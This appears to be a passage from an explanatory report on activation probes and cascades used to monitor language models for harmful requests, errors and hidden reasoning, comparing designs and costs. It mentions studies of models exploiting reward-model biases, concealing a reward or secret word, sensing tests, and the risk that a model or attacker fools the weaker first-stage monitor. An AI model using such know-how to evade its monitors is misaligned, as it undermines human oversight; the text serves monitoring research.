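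Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that good reconstruction proves only that a description picks out the right vector. Even a false description can do this if the reconstructor has learned which vector goes with it. They add that an activation recording only that a prompt looked artificial would have passed the same checks as a belief about being tested. This is a fair criticism of the word "belief", but in either case the activations held information, absent from the output, about how the situation resembled a test. The criticism matters more for individual statements, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves found many false ones, such as quotations from texts that did not contain them. They trust broad themes more than details, and give more weight to claims that appear at several neighbouring tokens.

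The same method shows that whether activations make information more usable depends on the reader. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blogger, the period of a book and the native language of an essay writer, phrasing each question in 32 ways. With almost every phrasing, the model did better when it saw descriptions of its own activations at four to eight random points in the text than when it saw the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did better still from the text alone, so the text already contained the information that the descriptions helped Qwen3-8B use.

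Activations may carry little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B thirty multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the correct option, then one in which it marked a wrong option. When the model answered this question wrongly, a judge had to tell from a description of the activation whether the square had caused the error. Neither longer training nor a better design of the reader that produced the description made the judge more accurate. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the missing information may not be in the activations.

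### Differences between layers

The information a simple probe can extract varies by layer. *It's How You Ask* (2026) describes probes trained to tell, from the activations of a 28-layer Llama model, whether a message was signed with a woman's or a man's name. The probes did no better than chance on the starting embeddings, averaged over the message. Accuracy peaked at 72% in layer 5 and was between 61% and 68% in most other layers.

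The best layer varies with the question and the model. Roy and colleagues found that the best layer for wrong trivia answers was 85% of the way through Qwen2.5-7B but 25% of the way through Pythia-6.9B, a model of almost the same size. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit the known biases of reward models. Just before the middle layer, the descriptions mentioned reward models and their biases in general. Two thirds of the way through, they mentioned only particular biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The model may start with the general idea and then turn it into specific plans, but a single case can't establish that.

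A reader of one layer can thus miss information that is easy to recover from another. Bazzani and Mossing tested models trained to keep a secret word. For six of the words, their reader recovered the secret more reliably from an early layer than from layer 24, the only layer it was trained on. Position in the text also mattered. The secret showed up mostly at the start of the model's reply, whereas signs that the model was inventing a record were spread throughout the invented passage.

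### Present, readable, used

When a probe succeeds, it is easy to confuse three claims: that the information is present in the activations, that a simple probe can extract it, and that the model uses it. The first claim holds for anything the text determines, because the map from text to activations is injective. But injectivity also makes the second claim harder to establish. If a representation loses no information, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough data can learn any task from it, so high accuracy may reflect the probe's own learning more than the base model's work. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) pointed out this problem before anyone had proved injectivity.

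Their remedy is the control task. The real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept wherever it occurred, so that "ferry" might count as an adverb in every sentence. No knowledge of language helps with such labels. A probe can get them right only by memorising which label belongs to which word. The gap between accuracy on the real task and on the control is the probe's selectivity. These are the results on the first layer of ELMo:

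| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network gains a tenth of a point on the real task and does almost as well on the nonsense task, so we can learn little about ELMo from its accuracy. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe was more accurate on the first layer because that layer makes the word itself easier to identify.

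Researchers still use the method, adapted to current models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will work when copied into another run. Earlier states work more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average AUROC of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

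According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, high selectivity indicates that the activations genuinely encode the property in question. That goes too far. Control tasks expose memorisation, but a probe that detects harmful requests by their length or tone would pass easily, because random labels have nothing to do with length or tone either. (How often probes learn such surface cues is a question for a later section.)

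Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a stricter comparison with two reference points. The floor is what some simple part of the input already predicts, and the ceiling is what the full input could predict at best. A probe's result is then the share of the distance it covers:

share = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg tried this on small transformers trained to combine the results of several scientific studies. When the test data changed, the probe's R², the proportion of variation it explained, fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe's share of the range between floor and ceiling was 0.78 before the change and 0.82 after. The data had become less informative, but the activations captured about the same share of the information that remained. Garg also rechecked four well-known studies that claimed language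 models represent geography, the state of a board game, truth and their users' demographics. Some of the claims were still supported when compared with a floor computed from the text, but the text itself largely explained others.

Even a signal that passes all these checks may not affect the model's behaviour. In *It's How You Ask*, probes could detect the gender of the name under a message, but changing the name had no effect on the model's replies. Probes could also easily detect the message's style, which did affect the replies. To find out whether a signal affects behaviour, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes.

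Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether a probe that reads truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct relies on the same features as the model's answers. They instructed the model to deceive and had it judge statements as true or false. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 16,384 features, then ranked these by their weight in the probe and separately by how strongly the model's answer responded to them. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high in both flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. On held-out statements the contrast was weaker, 12% against 8.5%. The experiment covers only one probe on one model, but much of what that probe read had little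 to do with the model's answers.

Some readings do connect to behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a system prompt in which even numbers earned a reward, followed by a user request for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then edited the description of one activation, changing "reward" to "penalty", turned both versions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activations. Odd answers became much more common, and the increase was larger than when they added a random vector.

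A monitor needs only a signal that reliably accompanies the behaviour, even if the signal doesn't cause it. Correcting the behaviour by changing that signal requires a causal connection. Roy and colleagues tested whether the signal their probes used to detect wrong answers could also correct them. In each of the seven models, they took the direction that separated right from wrong answers and added it to the activation just before the answer began, using six positive and negative strengths. No wrong answer became right in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

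Roy and colleagues offer two explanations. The direction may only accompany errors without causing them, or a push at a single layer and position may be too crude. A simpler explanation is that a model can't produce a fact it never learned, however far its activations move towards "knows the answer". The experiment counted only correct answers, so it would have missed a model that became more willing to admit ignorance. The zeros are also suspicious. Roy and colleagues report that the result held when the models chose their words partly at random, but one would then expect a few wrong answers to become correct by chance, with or without steering. The study is better evidence that this intervention fails than that the signal plays no role. In practice, a system that detects a likely error can decline to answer or look up the missing fact, which steering can't supply.

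## How is a small classifier built on activations?

The logistic probe described in the first section turns one vector into one score. But a language model produces a vector for every token of a conversation at every layer, so anyone building a probe must choose which vectors to read, how to combine them, what form of classifier to use, and what loss to train it with. These choices depend largely on the property being detected. For example, a single paragraph can make a text harmful, but recognizing that a mistake would be serious may require reading the whole conversation.

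### Layers

Most probes read one layer, which builders usually choose by trial and error. McKenzie and colleagues used cross-validation to compare layers of Llama-3.3-70B, repeatedly training a probe for each layer on four fifths of their synthetic data and testing it on the remaining fifth. Accuracy rose until layer 30 of 80 and then slowly fell. Tillman and Mossing got their best results about three quarters of the way through GPT-4o, while Kramár and colleagues simply take the middle layer of Gemini. In early experiments at Anthropic, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that probes still worked well up to the last layer. For properties of the text such as harmfulness, the exact layer seems to matter little once it is deep enough.

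Cunningham, Wei and colleagues avoid choosing among layers by joining the activations from all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4. They tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract dangerous information from a model, and about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. Probes on fewer layers always let more attacks through. However, joining all the layers means fitting many more weights. At the size of Gemma 3 27B, the joined vector would have 333,312 entries, compared with 5,376 for a single layer.

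### Tokens

A classifier can read the last token's vector, which is the only one that can reflect the whole text, or it can average the vectors of all the tokens. The evidence conflicts on which works better. In tests by McKenzie and colleagues, the last-token probe was consistently poor and a plain average was among the best. Tillman and Mossing found that averaging did substantially worse than reading the last token.

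At least two differences between the experiments could explain this, though neither experiment shows which one matters. McKenzie and colleagues trained on synthetic messages and tested on quite different material, such as medical notes, where the last token may play a different role. Tillman and Mossing mostly trained and tested on texts from the same collections, and they rescaled every vector to length one before averaging.

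### Pooling

Let h_t be the activation at token t in a text of T tokens, and let z_t = w·h_t + b be the probe's logit at that token, the sum before the sigmoid. Mean pooling averages the activations and scores the result once:

score = sigmoid(w · (h_1 + … + h_T)/T + b)

Because the weighted sum is linear, this gives the same result as computing z_t at every token, averaging, and applying the sigmoid. A builder can therefore train on one averaged vector per text and later apply the same w to single tokens. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues do this in their moving-average probe:

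e_t = α · sigmoid(z_t) + (1 − α) · e_(t−1), starting from e_0 = 0

score = the largest e_t in the text

The researchers set α to 0.5, so the newest token counts for half, the one before it for a quarter, and so on. Single activations vary much more than averages, so a w fitted only to averages can give extreme values on single activations. To prevent this, they penalised large weights 100 times more heavily than in their last-token probes.

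The third rule, the maximum over rolling means, averages the logits in every window of M consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average:

score = sigmoid(largest value of (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−M+1)) / M)

The table shows how the rules differ on two texts of 10,000 tokens, in which almost every token scores 0.02. The harmful text contains a passage of 20 consecutive tokens that each score 0.95, while the harmless text contains a single stray token that scores 0.95. For simplicity, the table averages scores rather than logits.

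| Pooling rule | Passage of 20 tokens | One stray token |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the whole text | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| Highest single token | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Moving average with α = 0.5, maximum | 0.95 | 0.485 |
| Highest 16-token mean | 0.95 | 0.078 |
| Highest 40-token mean | 0.485 | 0.043 |

The harmful passage barely changes the mean. The moving average passes 0.5 at the second harmful token, but two stray tokens in a row would also raise it to 0.72. The 16-token mean needs nine harmful tokens to pass 0.5. A 40-token window, the length McKenzie and colleagues use, is too long for this passage, so its mean peaks at 0.485. The window should be no longer than the shortest passage worth detecting.

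In *Speculative Probing*, Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026) tested this kind of dilution on documents of 2,048 tokens. They inserted a passage containing personal details into half of the documents and trained probes to detect it. A small neural network that read the average vector was right 72% of the time, whereas a probe that kept the highest-scoring tokens was right on all 100 test documents. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging, because the first probe read the last layer and the second read a middle one. The inserted passages also came from a different collection than the documents, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting the change of subject.

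### Learning which tokens count

Attention pooling learns how much weight each token deserves, using a second vector q:

a_t = exp(q·h_t) / (exp(q·h_1) + … + exp(q·h_T))

score = sigmoid(a_1(v·h_1) + … + a_T(v·h_T) + b)

Here v scores each token, as w did before, and q sets how much weight each score gets. The softmax probe of McKenzie and colleagues uses one vector for both purposes, with weights proportional to exp(z_t/φ). A very large φ makes the result approach the mean of the scores, and a very small φ makes it approach the maximum; they use φ = 5. Attention, softmax and mean pooling did best in their tests, with small differences between them, and the mean did best when there was little training data. They suggest these rules work because whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of it. The maximum came close only on a set of medical dialogues, where particular words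 may indicate the stakes.

Attention pooling looks expensive to run live, since every new token changes all the weights. Kramár and colleagues show that it needs only two stored numbers, the current weighted average A and the running total Z of the exponentials. When a token arrives, its exponential is added to Z, and then

A_new = A_old + β · (v·h_new − A_old), where β = exp(q·h_new) / Z_new

Long texts are a harder problem. Suppose q·h is higher by g on the 20 harmful tokens than on all the others. In a text of 100 tokens, the harmful ones get half the total weight if g is 1.4. In a text of 10,000 tokens, g must be 6.2. Training on short texts does little to produce so large a gap, and attention probes trained this way miss attacks in very long prompts, as a later section explains.

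Kramár and colleagues therefore replaced the weighted average with a maximum. Their MultiMax probe has several vectors v_1 to v_H, called heads, each of which keeps its own highest value:

score = sigmoid(max_t(v_1·y_t) + … + max_t(v_H·y_t) + b)

Here y_t is the activation after a small neural network has transformed it. Harmless tokens can't dilute a maximum, but a longer text offers more chances for a stray high value. The probe they selected for further tests is a compromise. It uses attention pooling inside each window of ten tokens,

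window value = (a_t(v·y_t) + … + a_(t−9)(v·y_(t−9))) / (a_t + … + a_(t−9))

and then takes the highest window.

### How complex should the classifier be?

The network that produces y_t has two layers of 100 units:

y = A_1 · ReLU(A_2 · h)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Without it, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix, and the probe would still be linear. ReLU lets the probe learn combinations such as the one in the previous section, where the answer depended on whether two languages differed.

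It is hard to say how much this helps, because the networks are usually combined with better pooling. In the experiments by Kramár and colleagues, a typical mean-pooled linear probe had a weighted error of 0.064, and the best of the more complex designs had 0.027. Training each design from 100 random starting points and keeping the run with the best validation result typically cut the error by only another 0.003. They also had AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to repeatedly rewrite programs and keeps the better ones, try about 2,500 designs. It came up with maximum pooling on its own, and its final design was about as good as their best hand-made ones.

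Training settings can matter more than the design. On ordinary classification tasks with Gemma 2 9B, the attention probe reached a median AUROC of 0.98, against 0.95 for logistic regression in earlier work. Kramár and colleagues' own linear probe reached only 0.81. They attribute this to their training settings, which they had tuned for probes with at least ten times as many weights. If a linear probe does badly, it is worth checking how it was trained before replacing it.

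### A loss for live use

The first section mentioned that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues changed the loss so that a live probe can give a harmless opening a low score even if harm follows. The change has two steps. They first smooth the logits over a sliding window of M tokens:

m_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−M+1)) / M

Then they compute the usual loss at every position from M onwards, and weight it by a softmax over the smoothed logits:

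loss = sum over t of u_t · ℓ_t, where u_t = exp(m_t/τ) / (sum over all positions j of exp(m_j/τ))

The term ℓ_t is −ln(sigmoid(m_t)) for a harmful exchange and −ln(1 − sigmoid(m_t)) for a harmless one. Here M = 16 and τ = 1. A larger τ would make the weights more equal.

For example, a harmful exchange might have three positions with smoothed logits of −4, −4 and 3, so that the probe scores the first two at 0.02 and the last at 0.95. The losses are 4.02, 4.02 and 0.05. Their ordinary average is 2.70, almost all of it from the low scores on the first two positions. The softmax gives those positions a weight of about 0.001 each and the last 0.998, so the weighted loss is only 0.06, and the probe is barely penalized for scoring the opening low.

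The classifier still incurs a large loss if it scores an entire harmful exchange as harmless. The weights always sum to one, so three logits of −4 would give a loss of 4.02. False alarms also incur a large loss. If the exchange with logits −4, −4 and 3 were in fact harmless, the weighted loss would be 3.04, compared with 1.03 for the ordinary average. This suits a live system, where one high score is enough to cut off an answer. Weighting by the logit's absolute value would not work, because it would again penalize a confident "harmless" score on the opening of a harmful exchange.

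Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested what each step contributes, with every probe set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The probe with neither smoothing nor softmax weighting let through the most attacks. Adding either one reduced the number, and adding both reduced it the most. Using both also worked better than a loss based on the highest score so far, which is harder to train with because only the highest-scoring position affects the weights. A window of about 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter or longer windows gave worse results.

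In use, they replace the sliding window with a moving average, which stores one number instead of the last 16. To match the average delay of a 16-token window, α must be about 0.12. The stray token in the example above would then raise the score to 0.13, compared with 0.078 for the window and 0.485 for α = 0.5.

### Asking the base model a question

The remaining methods use more computation than a plain probe. The most direct is to append a question to the input, which adds the computation discussed in the second section. By the question's last token, the base model's activations should contain the information relevant to the answer. Tillman and Mossing tried this with yes-or-no questions about harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions and the sentiment of film reviews.

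Prompted probing, as they call it, generally needed the fewest labelled examples. Its advantage over a plain last-token probe was largest when examples were scarce. It also performed well when they trained on English and tested on other languages. Placing the question both before and after the text helped only slightly more than placing it after. With 70,000 training prompts, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that their appended question did no better than the moving-average probe, which takes almost no compute to run. The question therefore seems worth the extra compute mainly when labels are hard to get.

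The base model's own yes-or-no answer was a strong competitor to the probes on harassment and violence. On the factual questions, every kind of probe did far better than the model's answer once trained on enough examples. So the activations held information about errors that was missing from the model's replies. Combining the probe with the reply did not substantially improve on the better of the two.

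The base model processes the appended question as text, so Tillman and Mossing worry that a model pushed by training towards deceiving its monitors might react to the question. A plain probe adds no text. They did not think this was a problem yet, because prompted probes were good at catching the model's own false answers. That is weak reassurance, since their experiment did not reward the model for fooling the probe.

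### Retraining the last layers

A linear probe can only use relationships between tokens that the base model has already computed, whereas a transformer layer can compute new ones through attention. This makes it attractive to retrain a copy of the base model's last layer. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained such a copy to complete the appended question with "harmful" or "not".

Retraining one layer worked almost as well as retraining a full copy of the model. The researchers also tried 2, 4, 8 and 16 layers and found no clear trend, since any gain was smaller than the differences between training runs. Surprisingly, on data similar to the training set, these classifiers had a much higher loss than fully retrained models that did equally well on the test. The researchers suspect that the large model's representations generalise better to new kinds of prompt, an advantage that can't show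 up in the training data. A builder who chose between the two on validation loss alone could therefore easily pick the wrong one.

### Polynomials that stop early

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, extend the linear probe with products of activations. Their classifier takes the mean-pooled vector h and computes

logit = b + w·h + Σ_r λ_(2,r)(u_(2,r)·h)² + Σ_r λ_(3,r)(u_(3,r)·h)³ + …

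up to the fifth power, with 64 terms at each power. The example of the two languages shows what a square can do. If each entry is 1 for French and 0 for English, then u = (1, −1) gives (first − second)², which is 1 when the languages differ and 0 when they match. One squared term solves a problem that no linear probe can.

The classifier is trained in stages. The linear part is fitted first and then frozen, the squares are fitted and frozen next, then the cubes, and so on. Each stage therefore produces a shorter version of the classifier that is usable without the higher powers. When the classifier runs, it stops computing as soon as the score is close enough to 0 or 1. When all the powers were trained at once instead, the shorter versions were unreliable.

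They compared the classifier with others on WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, many of them written to deceive. These are the F1 scores in percent:

| Base model | Linear | Neural network | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.0 | 88.5 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.5 | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 86.7 | 87.9 | 88.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.2 | 83.8 | 84.5 |

The gains over a linear probe are small, at most 1.4 points, though Oldfield and colleagues report improvements of up to 10% for particular categories of harm. Stopping early preserved most of the benefit with little more compute than a linear probe, but it saved little because even the full polynomial is small compared with the base model. On Gemma 3 27B, the full polynomial takes about 2.8 million operations once per prompt, while the base model takes 54 billion for every token.

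Unlike a neural network, the formula also shows exactly how much each pair of entries in h contributed to the classifier's output. For a request for instructions to build a nuclear bomb, the logit was 18.11, and the most important pairs contributed 0.005 each. An explanation spread over so many pairs is not much use to a person, and Oldfield and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to read.

### Sparse-autoencoder features

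A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a long list of feature values, nearly all zero. Tillman and Mossing trained one with about 512,000 features on 136 billion tokens of text, then on another 7.7 billion tokens of chat-formatted data. They took each feature's highest value in the text, kept the 1,000 features whose averages differed most between the two classes, and fit a logistic probe to those.

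Taking each feature's maximum across the tokens of a text works, but doing the same with raw activations made probes worse. A feature often stands for something recognisable, so its maximum records whether that thing occurred anywhere in the text. A single entry of a raw activation usually doesn't stand for anything recognisable. Rotating the residual stream would change every entry, and therefore the maxima, without changing the model's behaviour.

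With enough training data, this method beat the plain last-token probe on harassment, violence and wrong answers. For harassment, as few as ten features gave competitive results. The method did worse on film reviews when there were few examples, probably because the last token already summarises the sentiment and the other tokens add noise. It also transferred less well from English to other languages than a plain probe.

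Some of the advantage may come from using every token rather than from the features. Tillman and Mossing tried the mean and the maximum of raw activations, but not attention pooling. They note that Kantamneni and colleagues, and Smith and colleagues, tested many datasets and found that sparse autoencoders rarely beat the best alternative. The method also needs a trained autoencoder, which is a large expense if the operator doesn't already have one. When the method runs, the probe needs only its 1,000 chosen features, which take about 11 million operations per token at the width of Gemma 3 27B, compared with more than 5 billion for the full set.

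### Reusing the draft module

Many recent models come with a small draft module that speeds up generation through speculative decoding. The module predicts the next few tokens, and the base model checks them in a single pass, which takes less time than producing them one by one. In the Qwen3.5 models, the draft module is a single transformer layer. Its input at each position is the base model's last activation joined to the embedding of the next token.

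In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues turned this module into a classifier. At the end of the text, they replace the next token's embedding with a learned vector, run the module once, and apply a linear probe to its output. The module can attend to the entire text because speculative decoding has already stored the text's keys and values in memory. Training changes only the learned vector and the probe, which have 8,192 parameters in total for Qwen3.5-9B. A longer version repeats the step with up to five learned vectors. The classifier's own keys and values go into a temporary store, so they do not affect the text the model generates.

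Zhang and colleagues compared the method with MultiMax on four base models and four tasks: detecting contradictions between system and user instructions, repetitive reasoning, branching reasoning and unsafe prompts. They report that it matches or beats MultiMax in eight of the 16 combinations of model and task when each combination uses whichever number of learned vectors scored highest. With one vector throughout, it wins in six. The two reasoning tasks had only 200 test examples each, so differences of two or three points on them could easily be due to chance.

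| Task, on Qwen3.5-27B | MultiMax | Draft module, one vector |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory instructions | 93.5% | 91.3% |
| Repetitive reasoning | 89.5% | 90.5% |
| Branching reasoning | 81.5% | 85.0% |
| Unsafe prompts | 77.8% | 76.2% |

The method did better on unfamiliar data. On Qwen3.5-9B, the researchers trained classifiers on one set of unsafe prompts and tested them on WildGuardMix. The draft-module classifier with two vectors was right 79% of the time, compared with 69% for MultiMax. Results were weaker on MiniCPM4.1, whose draft module was trained separately after the base model was finished. For branching reasoning, the draft-module classifier scored 66.5%, below even a simple neural network on the last token. Most of the other probes also did worse on MiniCPM4.1, so the draft module may not be the cause.

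The draft module from Zhang and colleagues takes less computation than MultiMax only for texts longer than about 500 tokens, although they describe it as taking much less. A transformer layer of the usual proportions and a width of 4,096 takes roughly 400 million operations per pass, whereas MultiMax takes about 0.8 million per token. Most prompts in the safety task have fewer than 50 tokens. A monitor that scores every new token would also have to run the draft layer again each time, while MultiMax only has to update its running maxima. The draft module is therefore better suited to giving a single verdict on a long prompt or a finished answer.

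## How well do these classifiers perform against separate ones?

A probe takes so little computation that it can be worth using even if it doesn't beat the best separate classifier. An operator needs to know how large a separate classifier would have to be to match it, and whether the two work better together. Three studies compare probes and separate classifiers directly. In the two that give sizes, the best probes did about as well as separate classifiers 2% to 17% the size of the base model. In the third, a probe did nearly as well as a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

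### What size of classifier does a probe match?

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared their auxiliary models with four separate classifiers from the same model family, Claude 3 Sonnet. These use 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much compute as the base model. All the classifiers were trained on the same set of about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get help with biological weapons and half harmless. They were given only the user's prompt, without the answer.

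The test contained about 6,500 harmful prompts. Some 4,000 were dangerous biology questions that the researchers had disguised, partly in ways that did not occur in the training data. The other 2,500 came from red-teamers, people who try to get past a system's safeguards in order to test it, and had drawn a harmful answer from a model in the later Claude 3.5 series. Many of the harmless prompts only sounded harmful, so false alarms were probably more common than they would be on ordinary traffic. This is the order in which the classifiers finished, from worst to best:

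| Classifier | Cost as a share of the base model's |
|---|---|
| Probe on the mean of all tokens | 0.1% (illustrative) |
| Smallest separate classifier | 0.6% |
| Second-smallest separate classifier | 2% |
| Moving-average probe, and probe on an appended question (about equal) | 0.1% (illustrative) and 3% |
| Third separate classifier | 9% |
| Largest separate classifier, and one retrained layer (about equal) | 25% and 4.25% (illustrative) |
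| Fully retrained copy of the base model | 100% |

The compute figures are illustrative because the actual ones are confidential. Judging by the operation counts in the second section, 0.1% is, if anything, too high for the plain probes.

The mean probe and the moving-average probe have the same weights and differ only in pooling, so changing the pooling alone moved the probe from last place to above a classifier 2% the size of the base model.

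Cunningham, Peng and colleagues note that separate classifiers might be the better choice if a company trained small models on much more data or had them imitate a larger one. A more serious limitation is that nobody tried to fool these particular classifiers. The red-teamers had attacked other models and did not know that the probes existed. An auxiliary model might be easier to fool than a separate classifier, because it is part of the model under attack.

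McKenzie and colleagues studied conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, using training and test data that differ much more from each other. They trained their probes on synthetic messages and tested them on about 6,500 conversations from six other collections, including medical notes, requests to use software tools and posts about mental health. They compared the probes with separate classifiers built from Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, some retrained for the task and others only prompted. The prompted models often refused to judge such material, so the researchers compared the probabilities each model assigned to two possible verdicts.

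The probes on Llama-3.3-70B reached an average AUROC above 0.91 across the collections. They did better than all the 1B models, the prompted and retrained versions of the 12B Gemma, and the prompted 8B Llama. The retrained 8B Llama, the prompted 27B Gemma and the prompted 70B Llama did better than the probes. The retrained 8B Llama also beat the retrained 12B Gemma, which shows how much performance depends on training. McKenzie and colleagues suspect their settings for the 12B model were poor.

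The probes look worse at a low false positive rate. When 1% of low-stakes conversations were falsely flagged, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55%. The prompted 8B Llama also beat the probes on this measure, despite its lower AUROC. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the language models could work alone in a system where false alarms directly affect users.

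Even these figures probably overstate how well every classifier performs. GPT-4o rated each test conversation from 1 to 10 for how much was at stake, and the researchers removed those rated 4 to 7 and any it was unsure about. Real traffic includes conversations in the middle of the scale. GPT-4o also labelled the training data, so the probes may partly have learned what GPT-4o considers "high-stakes", though its labels agreed well with human annotators' labels.

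A few labelled examples from the collection where the probe will be used can change the ranking. Adding 32 such conversations improved the probes significantly, and with enough of them the probes beat the prompted 70B Llama. McKenzie and colleagues did not give the same examples to the retrained language models, so this result doesn't show that probes make better use of new data. The benefit of examples from the target collection may help explain why Tillman and Mossing, who mostly trained and tested on the same collections, found that some probes beat prompting without added examples.

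Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report the best result for a single probe. They compared their all-layer probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with two separate classifiers, Haiku 4.5 retrained for the task and an internal model about a third of Haiku's size. All three read a request together with its answer. When each was set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the probe missed fewer of the roughly 7,000 recorded attacks than the smaller classifier, and only slightly more than Haiku 4.5. The probe needed only a quarter of the training data, and more data did not improve it.

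However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Setting all the thresholds on ordinary conversations hides this difference, because few of those conversations are about science. A chemist or biologist who uses the service every day would notice the extra flags.

### Cascades

A weak classifier can still save most of the cost of a strong one if it decides which cases the strong one has to see. In a cascade, the first classifier reads everything and passes on only the cases that score above its threshold. The average cost is

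cost = c1 + f × c2

where c1 and c2 are the costs of the two classifiers and f is the share of traffic that reaches the second. Suppose the probe costs 0.1% as much as the base model, the second classifier costs 25%, and the probe passes on 5.5% of the traffic. The total is 0.1% + 5.5% × 25%, or about 1.5% of the base model's cost. Running the second classifier on everything would cost 25%, about 17 times as much.

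The second classifier accounts for nearly all of the 1.5%. Eliminating the probe's compute would save 0.1 percentage points, while a more accurate probe that passed on half as many cases would save 0.7. In a cascade, improving the probe's accuracy therefore saves more than reducing its compute. The formula assumes that the cases passed on are of average length. If they tend to be long, f should be the share of tokens passed on, not the share of conversations.

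A first stage that classifies better can still be the wrong choice. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used a fully retrained copy of the base model as the second stage, so c2 was 100%. With a total budget of 5%, the moving-average probe leaves enough money to pass on 4.9% of prompts. One retrained layer, at 4.25%, leaves enough for 0.75%. The retrained layer generally made the better first stage, but below a budget of about 5% the probe won. Both could cut the total cost more than tenfold without a significant loss in performance. (The exact crossover depends on the illustrative costs.)

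McKenzie and colleagues instead sent the cases with probe scores closest to the median to the second stage, reasoning that very high and very low scores were already fairly certain. They then averaged the two classifiers' scores. Running the retrained 8B Llama on the 40% of cases nearest the median worked as well as running it on all of them. When a language model beat the probe on its own, the cascade typically matched that model's performance with a half to a third of the compute.

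This rule suits the paper's test because exactly half the conversations are high-stakes, so the median score falls between the two groups. In a service where ten requests in a million are harmful, the median request is clearly harmless. The rule would then send many ordinary requests to the second classifier and leave the highest-scoring ones to the probe alone. An operator would have to select cases near the decision threshold instead.

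### Cases the first stage loses

In the simplest kind of cascade, the second classifier checks only the requests that the first one passes on. Suppose the first classifier is a probe that passes on 90% of harmful requests, and the second would catch 95% if it checked them all. The cascade can't catch more than 90%, however good the second classifier becomes. If the two miss requests independently of each other, the cascade catches 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%.

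Operators therefore set the first threshold low and accept many false alarms, which at this stage only use extra computation. Before they used probes, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built a cascade from two separate classifiers and set the first to send the vast majority of known attacks to the second, which received about 10% of all traffic. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that their probes could serve as first filters at false positive rates of 20% to 40%, where they catch far more than 43%. By the formula, a second classifier that needs 25% as much computation as the base model would then add 5% to 10% to the computation needed to run the base model, which would remove much of the saving.

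A low threshold on the first classifier in a cascade protects better against accidental misses than against deliberate attacks. An attacker needs to fool only this weaker classifier, because the stronger one runs only on exchanges that the first has flagged. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that good results on a fixed set of prompts may therefore not hold against attackers. Running the first classifier, a probe, while the base model writes its answer reduces the risk somewhat, since an exchange that isn't flagged at first can still reach the second classifier later.

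Yet Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a cascade was often slightly better than its second classifier alone. The first stage can only take cases away, but these include some of the second classifier's false alarms. If the second classifier flags 1% of harmless prompts, the first passes on 5%, and their mistakes are unrelated, then the cascade flags only 0.05% of harmless prompts. The operator can then lower the second classifier's threshold to catch more harmful prompts at the original false positive rate. If both classifiers made exactly the same mistakes, the first would remove none of the second's false alarms and the operator would gain nothing.

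### Combining two scores

For the same reason, averaging the scores of two classifiers should help. McKenzie and colleagues tested their probe on a question from someone who had used emergency exit doors to collect a food delivery and wondered whether this was very wrong. The probe classified the question as high-stakes, but no longer did so when they deleted the word "emergency". A language model that reads the whole question would probably not make that mistake, so the average of the two scores might stay below the threshold. When a conversation really is high-stakes, both scores should be high, so their average should be too.

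A simple model shows how much this can help. Suppose each classifier's logit is the correct signal plus a random error with standard deviation s, and the errors of the two classifiers have correlation r. The error of the average then has standard deviation

s × √((1 + r) / 2)

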